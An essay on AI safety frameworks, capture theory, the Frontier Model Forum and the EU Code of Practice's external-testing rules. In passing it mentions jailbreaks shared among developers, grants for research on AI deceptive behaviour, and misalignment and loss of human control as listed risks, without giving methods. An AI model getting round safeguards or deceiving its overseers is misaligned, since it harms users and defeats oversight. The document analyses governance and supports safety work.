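# Industry-Written AI Safety Standards: The Frontier Model Forum, Company Safety Frameworks and External Accountability

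## What would it mean for AI safety standards to be captured?

AI safety standards set out what developers have to do to keep their AI systems from causing serious harm. Developers themselves have written most of the standards for frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Many large developers have published their own standards in policies known as safety frameworks, and several also work on common guidance through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Lawmakers have begun to build on these documents. Some critics call this arrangement regulatory capture, while its defenders reply that the companies know their models best.

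OpenAI's handling of biological risk is a clear example. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, contains a rule about models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote the rule, tests its own models against it, and decides whether a model has crossed the line it sets. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before any safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That decision matters because a model just past the line calls for different safeguards from one on the cusp. OpenAI may well have drawn the line in the right place and measured honestly, but outsiders have little way of telling.

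### What a safety framework contains

METR's comparison of the twelve company safety frameworks published by December 2025 is a convenient overview, although METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and so is not a disinterested observer. The comparison lists which elements each framework contains but does not assess how strong they are.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
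|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse, in the model and in access to it | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
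| Full elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How the company revises the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies, in other words, provided for changing their rules, and eight named conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

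Most frameworks cover the risks that a model could help people make biological weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Otherwise, the companies' lists differ a good deal. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), Meta covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Cohere focuses on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

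The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. OpenAI's rule for biology, in the version METR quoted in December 2025, has two levels. A model reaches the lower level, High, if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security controls during development. A model reaches the higher level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards during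 development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Suppose OpenAI's testers recruit people with some undergraduate biology, give half of them the model and the other half only the older tools, and ask both groups to plan the steps towards a known pathogen. The group with the model does better by some margin. The trial result doesn't determine whether that margin is "meaningful", so somebody has to decide. If it is, engineers add refusals and filters, and other staff try to break them. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is "sufficiently" small, which the trial result doesn't determine either.

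*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter version. A company would first state its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it is prepared to accept. It would then use measurable indicators of risk and control to set how much control a given level of risk requires, and it would pause if it could not achieve that control. OpenAI's rule as worded puts no number on either risk or control. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks often leave unclear who has the final word or a veto.

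Writers on the subject often blur the distinctions between four terms: standard, benchmark, evaluation and audit. A standard, such as the if-then rule, states what a product or organisation must do, so that someone can judge whether it conforms. A benchmark is a fixed test that gives models comparable scores, such as LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions that Anthropic used when it assessed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluation is any test of what a model can or tends to do, and Anthropic's assessment of the same model also included trials of how much it helped novices. An audit is an outside examination of whether a company meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. A company can run excellent evaluations and report high benchmark scores without any outsider having audited it.

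### From voluntary pledges to twelve frameworks

The frameworks grew out of promises such as the voluntary commitments on AI by companies that the White House published in 2023. Anthropic released the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats both as examples of self-governance that also shaped what came after. One expert interviewed for the paper thought such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. The paper adds that this need not be harmful, and that self-regulation can often do good.

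The larger step came in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each promised to publish a protocol for evaluating and reducing severe risks from its models. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also did not count documents from the other two, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

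### What would prove capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its classic form in 1971. He argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His examples were occupational licences and state limits on the weight of trucks, and he and his followers were concerned about rules that keep competitors out.

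Many later writers found capture wherever an industry gained from a rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy, and they define the term more strictly. In their sense, capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry, and when the industry's own intent and action bring this about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to supply:

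- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent on the industry's part, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable share of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to prove capture. Almost any regulation moves money around, so nearly all regulation has winners. The standard of proof is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now defunct agency that controlled entry into the airline business, comes closest among American cases, but even there they find the proof that the airlines caused the shift elusive. They accept that such a strict standard may miss some real capture, but they chose it because they believe false diagnoses are currently more common than missed cases.

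The public interest is the hardest part of the test to apply to AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 distinct goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but interviewees also named innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment, and these goals can conflict. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, but this helps only where a legislature has already acted.

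Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish or replace the rule. They add a form that Stigler's followers largely overlooked, corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less strict or less costly than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Most of the worry about capture in AI is about this corrosive form.

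Industry can also influence officials without pressure or favours. Officials who deal constantly with an industry may come to share its assumptions and vocabulary, which is known as cultural capture. They may also depend on its expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have the knowledge but also a stake in the answer. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the firms deliberately set out to shape officials' thinking for private gain and the public lost by it. Wei and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence but does not list intent as a separate condition. Many disputes over whether AI policy is "captured" probably stem from this difference. An official who relies on a company's description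 of its own model, because there is no other, could count as captured under the looser definition but not the stricter one.

### What the interviews found

The study by Wei and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how AI companies try to influence American policy, though it is now rather old. In January and February 2024, the lead author held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with people who had experience as congressional staff, five were with researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were with people in Europe. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

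Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and remedies policymakers consider, most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. The other channels were influence over academic research (10), the selective release or withholding of information (9), the status officials accord to technical experts and executives (7), and influence over the media (7). Interviewees mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

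Some of the interviewees' remarks are closely relevant to standards that developers write. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, since that spares them new costs and forces rivals to meet the same standard. The staffer also said that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have the numbers and the other side does not. Other interviewees worried about private auditors and standards bodies, where industry can commit more people and money than anyone else.

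Yet most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured, and the researchers caution against saying that it was. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most, so 15 out of 17 measures agreement among a small, non-random group about a prepared list, not how often companies use a channel or whether it works. By design, the study also left out the ways in which industry influence might benefit the public, although the researchers regard some industry participation as inevitable, and as desirable because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. There was also little regulation to capture, because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet being enforced in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

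### Why a body founded by industry fits the definition badly

Capture in the strict sense requires an organization to shift from where it started. Critics can test this for a public agency by comparing what it does now with the task a legislature gave it. The companies created the FMF, so it had no earlier independence to lose and cannot be captured in this sense. The same would be true of the self-regulatory body that, according to reports in September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning.

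The charge of capture makes more sense when a legislature writes the companies' own practices into law or a regulator accepts them as proof of compliance, because these public bodies had a choice. A critic can then ask what the public body would otherwise have required and what the companies did to change its mind. Under the idea of corrosive capture, a critic can also compare the actual rule with the one the public interest would recommend, even if nobody ever adopted it, but must then state and defend the recommended rule.

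A body can also do harm without anyone having captured it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. Still, Olney's reasoning would apply equally to a body that the railways had founded themselves, because weak supervision can take the place of stronger supervision, whoever set it up.

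### External accountability

For bodies like these, it is more useful to ask whether anyone outside can hold the companies to account. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability in terms of an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to tell the forum what it did and why, the forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his terms apply to companies with little difficulty, since the actor can be an organisation and the obligation can be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Accountability is external when the forum is outside the company, which rules out the company's own board and safety committees.

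Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The sanction may be informal, such as damaging publicity, and may come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office usually cannot punish the agency it criticises, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. On this definition, a company that publishes its safety framework has been transparent, which accountability requires, but is not yet accountable to anyone. Consulting outsiders on a draft does not make the company accountable either, since accountability concerns conduct after the fact.

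This raises four questions about any AI safety standard. The first is who writes it, because a forum needs a standard to judge conduct against. The second is who can change it, because a judgement loses most of its force if the company can alter the standard beforehand. The third is who checks conformity, because the forum needs information it can trust. The fourth is who can impose a consequence, because an adverse finding may have no effect without one.

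For OpenAI's biology rule, taken purely as company policy, the answer to the first three questions is OpenAI. The fourth has no formal answer, only the possibility of bad publicity or of customers and staff leaving. California's Senate Bill 53 has since supplied one by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

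## Who runs the Frontier Model Forum, and what can it make its members do?

OpenAI alone decides what its biology rule says, but it discusses such rules with its rivals. Staff from six developers work together in the FMF on guidance about where to set capability thresholds, how to test for them and which safeguards to apply. If a developer ignored the guidance, its case would show what the FMF can do.

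The four founders announced the FMF in July 2023. Their joint statement, published on Google's blog as *Frontier Model Forum*, gave it four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments and others, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The FMF has since dropped the last objective. By September 2026, its website listed three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on large risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

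### Members and directors

The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations rather than charities. Many such organisations lobby for their industry, but the FMF has a policy against lobbying.

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026. They are half of the twelve companies whose published safety frameworks METR counted. The other six, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, are not members.

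The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining as of September 2024. An applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. A frontier model is defined as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can qualify. The applicant must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. Its safety reviews must be ones that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", a condition that a company can meet without ever having delayed a release. It must also commit to taking part in workshops and helping fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

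Each member appoints one director, according to the FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which Siviq, a website that republishes such filings, has made available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists the six:

| Company | Director | Position at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
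| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, most of the directors work on policy rather than research. All of them work for companies whose conduct the FMF's guidance addresses. The tax return nonetheless lists four of the five directors at the time as "independent". On this form, that roughly means a director takes no pay from the organisation and does no significant business with it, so an executive of a member company can qualify. The fifth was apparently Chris Meserole, who runs the FMF as its salaried executive director.

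In July 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with people of diverse backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. The same promise was still on the FMF's website, in the same words, in May 2024. The annual report does not mention an advisory board, and in September 2026 the website's description of governance covered only the executive director and a board of members' representatives. There is no public sign that the advisory board ever met, and no public explanation of what happened to the plan. The advisory board would have had no power over the companies, but it was the only part of the original design that gave people from outside the industry a standing role in running the FMF.

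### Money and staff

Members' fees pay for the FMF. In the year to June 2024, it received $2.0 million in dues and spent just over $1.0 million, including about $400,000 on salaries and benefits, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising. Revenue for the 2025 financial year was $3 million. These totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 per company per year, paid first by the four founders and then by six members, although neither document states the fee.

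Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him started in March 2024. The annual report contains no headcount. A budget of this size can support a small staff that convenes experts and edits reports, but it would hardly cover regular inspections of six of the largest AI developers, even if the members agreed to them.

The tax return also shows that the FMF had no outside audit of its accounts for that year and no whistleblower policy. That was its first year of operation, and it may have introduced both since.

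### How it writes its guidance

The FMF has five workstreams, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page in June 2026: biology, cyber, nuclear, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. The nuclear workstream is the newest and does not appear in the annual report. By the end of July 2026 the FMF had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes these on the design of safety frameworks and the evaluations they rely on:

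| Date | Title | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Issue brief |
| November 2024 | Components of Safety Frameworks | Issue brief |
| December 2024 | Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations | Issue brief |
| February 2025 | Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks | Issue brief |
| April 2025 | Frontier Capability Assessments | Technical report |
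| May 2025 | Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds | Issue brief |
| June 2025 | Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |
| June 2025 | Frontier Mitigations | Technical report |
| August 2025 | Third-Party Assessments | Technical report |
| February 2026 | Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks | Technical report |

These publications cover most of the decisions a company makes when writing a framework, including when to bring in an outside assessor. For instance, the brief on biosafety thresholds describes what the annual report calls an "emerging industry consensus" on the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. OpenAI makes the same kind of decision when it sets its threshold for High.

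The FMF has described its methods in most detail for its biology work. It held bi-monthly working groups in which biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies discussed threats, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards, and these discussions informed three briefs. Although outsiders contributed, the briefs present the members' view. The annual report describes one of them as the "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms".

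That brief, from March 2025, proposes three tiers for the results of biological safety evaluations: some for the public, some for trusted expert networks and some that stay private. Restricting access makes sense because a detailed account of what a model knows about a pathogen could help an attacker. But an outsider needs those results to judge whether OpenAI drew its line in the right place, and the companies that produce them also worked out which ones to withhold.

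The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page promises "rigorous expert review" of all cyber materials before release. It says such publications can create security risks, so the review is at least partly meant to keep dangerous details out, which is different from checking whether the guidance is strict enough. The page does not name the reviewers, and the annual report mentions neither public comment on drafts nor any way to record dissent. Guidance that six competitors must all be able to accept will probably recommend little more than the most reluctant of them is willing to do, though it may still recommend more than companies outside the Forum do now.

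### The AI Safety Fund

The founders set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with support from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. A second round in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The FMF puts the total awarded at more than $10 million, which presumably includes some grants outside the two rounds.

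The non-profit SecureBio used a grant to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs and micrographs. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial threats. A review of the hazards was still pending when the annual report appeared, so Nemesys had not yet released them.

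The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would wind down, and the FMF took over. The FMF, whose directors come from the AI companies, now manages money for research into the dangers of those companies' models. There is no evidence in the available documents that the FMF has interfered with a grantee. But the change removed a layer of separation between the fund and the companies, and one of the fund's stated purposes is to enable independent evaluations.

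### Sharing threats and vulnerabilities

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the information has to fall into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards);
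- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.

A company that receives such information may use it only for listed purposes, which include evaluations, safeguards, safety research and preparation for incidents. If Anthropic's staff find a prompt that makes their model answer requests it would normally refuse, they can pass it to Google through the FMF. Google's engineers can then test their own model against the prompt and fix any weakness they find. Google may not use the prompt for purposes unrelated to safety or security.

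The FMF reports that this has worked. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions exchanges of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the brief of May 2026 claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither gives the number of exchanges, an example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result, or the name of a company that shared or withheld information. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because attackers could use a published jailbreak. Even so, the evidence for these results consists of the FMF's own general statements.

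Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models by training on the outputs, a practice known as adversarial distillation. This raises a safety concern, since the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, but it also threatens the three companies' revenue. The case shows that rivals will cooperate when safety and commercial interest align, but it is much weaker evidence that they would cooperate when safety costs them money.

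The FMF distinguishes information-sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government authority that something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. It recommends that taking part in a sharing arrangement should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. That is a reasonable worry for any scheme that depends on candour, but it also means that five competitors might know of a weakness in a model while the regulator does not. The FMF hopes to extend the arrangement to other developers and is exploring appropriate sharing with governments, so that gap may narrow.

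### No power to audit or punish

As far as the public record shows, the FMF asks members to pay a fee, take part in workshops, show evidence of good practice when they join and, if they signed the agreement, respect the limits on shared information. Its published membership conditions give it no right to inspect members, test their models or demand documents after they join. Nor do they provide for censure, suspension or expulsion, and the annual report and the website's account of governance add nothing on these points. The FMF's bylaws may allow for expulsion, as those of membership bodies often do, but its list of publications and news from July 2023 to July 2026 includes no finding against a member.

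No published procedure makes anyone responsible for checking whether members still meet the Forum's conditions of admission. The Forum could have used those conditions to supervise its members. For example, a member would stop meeting them if it changed its safety reviews so that the reviews could no longer delay a release.

Disciplining a member would also be awkward for the FMF. The accused company would sit on the board with its competitors, and the FMF could lose about a sixth of its income if the company left. A joint decision by rivals to punish one of them might raise questions under antitrust law, which already affects what they can share. The other members might still want to discipline a company whose recklessness damaged them all, but there is no public instance of them trying.

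The FMF is not a forum to which the companies are accountable in Bovens's sense. They do not have to justify their conduct to it, and it has no known way to penalize them if they do not. Each company decides whether to follow its guidance.

### The charge of credibility without control

Critics have doubted the FMF since it was founded. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club" and mocked the idea that self-regulation tends to go well. The more serious criticism is that membership works as a credential. A company needs a "track record of safety" to join, so an official or a customer may take membership as a sign that someone has checked the company and continues to do so. Companies would gain the reputation that comes with supervision without submitting to any. Olney thought in 1892 that the railways could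 benefit from their commission in much the same way.

In the FMF's defence, it was never meant to supervise anyone, so it would be odd to call it a failed regulator. The founders described it as "one vehicle" for discussion and action across organisations, and said they wanted to support governments' efforts. Dupré wrote that it claimed to be seeking to "enforce" safe development, but the founders' statement did not use that word. As a way to pool knowledge, the FMF has achieved a fair amount on a few million dollars a year. It has produced technical guidance, created a channel between competitors who would otherwise have had little reason to trust one another, and helped fund benchmarks that outsiders can use.

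This reply seems largely right, but the FMF's own statements make it harder to defend. The founders spoke of "ensuring" safe and responsible development, and the annual report states that the FMF "seeks to ensure" that the most advanced systems remain safe and secure, although an organisation that can only advise its members cannot ensure this.

The FMF's policy against lobbying also does not keep it out of public policy. Between September 2024 and March 2026 it submitted five comments to the American government, on subjects from the misuse of models to the security of AI agents. In June 2026 Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, but he then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the FMF's, "rather than creating entirely new channels" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*,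 2026). This advice may be sound, and it falls short of lobbying for a bill, but it is close to the agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now appear to want a body that does more than the Forum. They are planning a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

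## How do the developers' own documents become the yardstick others use?

The FMF's guidance does not bind its members, but officials, standards committees and auditors can borrow it for their own rules. A company might put a practice into its safety framework, the FMF might then describe it as something its members do, and a government code or formal standard might turn that description into a requirement. The evidence is good for steps where there is a citation, matching text or a company employee on the drafting committee, but for other steps there is only a resemblance. Critics nonetheless tend to treat the whole route as established.

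Outside testing is a useful provision to trace from developers' documents to the standards others use, because developers have a clear stake in its wording. A strict rule would require them to show unreleased models to outsiders and could delay a launch.

### From the frameworks to the FMF

The first step is that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) presents its six members' practices as those of the whole field. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its April 2025 report on how developers test for dangerous abilities, names all six members' frameworks and explains that it mostly describes those members' practices, yet calls itself "a field-wide perspective".

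The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which followed in August, is more modest. It presents the members' approaches as "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" and points out that no such standards exist yet. It describes three jobs that outside assessors can do:

- confirmation, in which they check the company's own evaluations, by repeating them or by reviewing the methods and the reasoning;
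- robustness, in which they apply methods of their own or attack the model's safeguards;
- supplementation, in which they lend the company's staff expertise or extra hands.

Suppose OpenAI concludes that a model falls just short of its High threshold for biology. An assessor doing confirmation might ask whether OpenAI's questions about laboratory protocols test the skill that holds amateurs back. An assessor working on robustness would choose the questions. A virologist hired for supplementation might only write questions for OpenAI, which would be useful but would not be an audit, because the virologist would give no opinion on OpenAI's conclusion.

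The FMF lets the developer choose among these jobs and decide their timing and depth. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", to complement internal processes rather than replace them. It even allows company staff to carry out some of the open-ended tests it lists under robustness, if they are independent enough of the teams that did the original work. Its reasons for leaving so much open are that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, that repeating a full set of tests is expensive, and that some of the developer's methods may be too sensitive to share.

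The companies' own wording is about as loose as "where appropriate," which is broad enough to cover both OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 provides for independent evaluation of a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. Anthropic's policy that summer committed the company to seek outside experts' input on its assessments, which does not necessarily involve letting them test the model.

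### What the European Union asks for

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Its part on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a company that signs to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own evaluations. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

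Under one of two exceptions, a company can skip the outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To show this, the company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and have no other known feature that would materially raise the risk. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think it unsafe. The reference model must also have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. A model from early 2025 could therefore serve as the reference even if no outsider had tested it.

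In practice, this exemption should help companies most with smaller or cheaper versions of models they already sell. A model that is clearly better at biology than all its predecessors should not qualify for an exemption on biological risk. But the company makes the comparison itself, and it can ignore small gains in ability that it thinks do not materially increase the risk.

The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much allowance is enough. If the FMF is right that few organisations can do this work, companies may need this exception fairly often.

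| | Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders test | When the developer finds it appropriate | Before release, unless an exception applies |
| Who chooses them | The developer | The developer, within criteria for expertise and security |
| Access to the model | The minimum necessary; a version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards |
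| Time allowed | No minimum | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The Code also forbids companies to store or analyse the testers' inputs and outputs without permission, so that the companies cannot learn what the testers are looking for.

On this provision, the companies' looser language did not become the European rule. The FMF's August report cannot have influenced the rule, because the Commission had published the Code 25 days earlier. The Code may have had some influence on the report, which uses the EU's term "systemic risks" in passing but does not discuss the Code's requirements.

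Other parts of the Code look much more like company practice. Every signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out risk tiers and the safeguards for each. Several companies had been publishing such documents since 2023, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Code's test for similarly safe models also works much like the "relative capability assessment" in the FMF's April report, in which a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe enough. This second link is only an inference, because the drafters might have taken the idea from the FMF, from a company directly, or from product regulation, where comparison with an approved product is a common shortcut.

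### Who wrote the Code, and who had their ear

The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the text rather than leaving it to companies. They began in September 2024, and some 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, Euronews (2025) reported. Nine of the experts signed the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the nine describe themselves as independent and say they took in feedback from providers, civil society and other experts over several rounds.

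Access to the chairs and vice-chairs was unequal, however. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that providers of general-purpose models had dedicated workshops with them, without other stakeholders present. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* confirms that such workshops were planned for providers and for representatives of member states. It adds that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, so the gap may have narrowed towards the end.

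In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German organisation, alleged in *Coded for Privileged Access* that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". The report drew on interviews with people involved and on lobbying papers, including one that Meta wrote against the second draft of the Code of Practice. Some participants agreed with the complaint. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry, though writers were also in dispute with that industry over the Code's copyright rules.

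The text on outside testing did change between drafts. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft, from November 2024, under which signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". That draft gave the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) and suitable third parties as examples of testers. The final rule has the company appoint the evaluators and mentions the AI Office only as a source of help for smaller firms. Its two exceptions may have excused some models that the first draft's general promise would have covered. But "sufficient" is vague, and the final version is much more exact about the access and time testers should get.

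Other changes are harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final safety chapter has ten, but the drafters may have merged some. The third draft also contained no key performance indicators and said that none should be expected in the final version. It presented the omission as a trade-off for more precise commitments on reporting.

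The campaigners have good evidence that companies had privileged access and used it to argue for weaker rules, but less evidence that the lobbying caused particular changes. The law may also explain some of those changes. The chairs mention "challenging legal constraints" as well as difficult trade-offs, and a code that explains how to comply with the AI Act can hardly demand much more than the Act does. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, critics would have to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of the law, probably by matching a company's request to a change the law did not require.

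### From the Code to other people's criteria

Outside assessors have started to use the Code as a reference point. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an indicator from a non-profit that rates AI companies, compares the practices of eight developers, from Anthropic to Alibaba Cloud, with the Code's rule on external evaluators. This link is documented, but the wording being reused is the stricter European version rather than the FMF's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate norms that shape expectations well beyond the EU.

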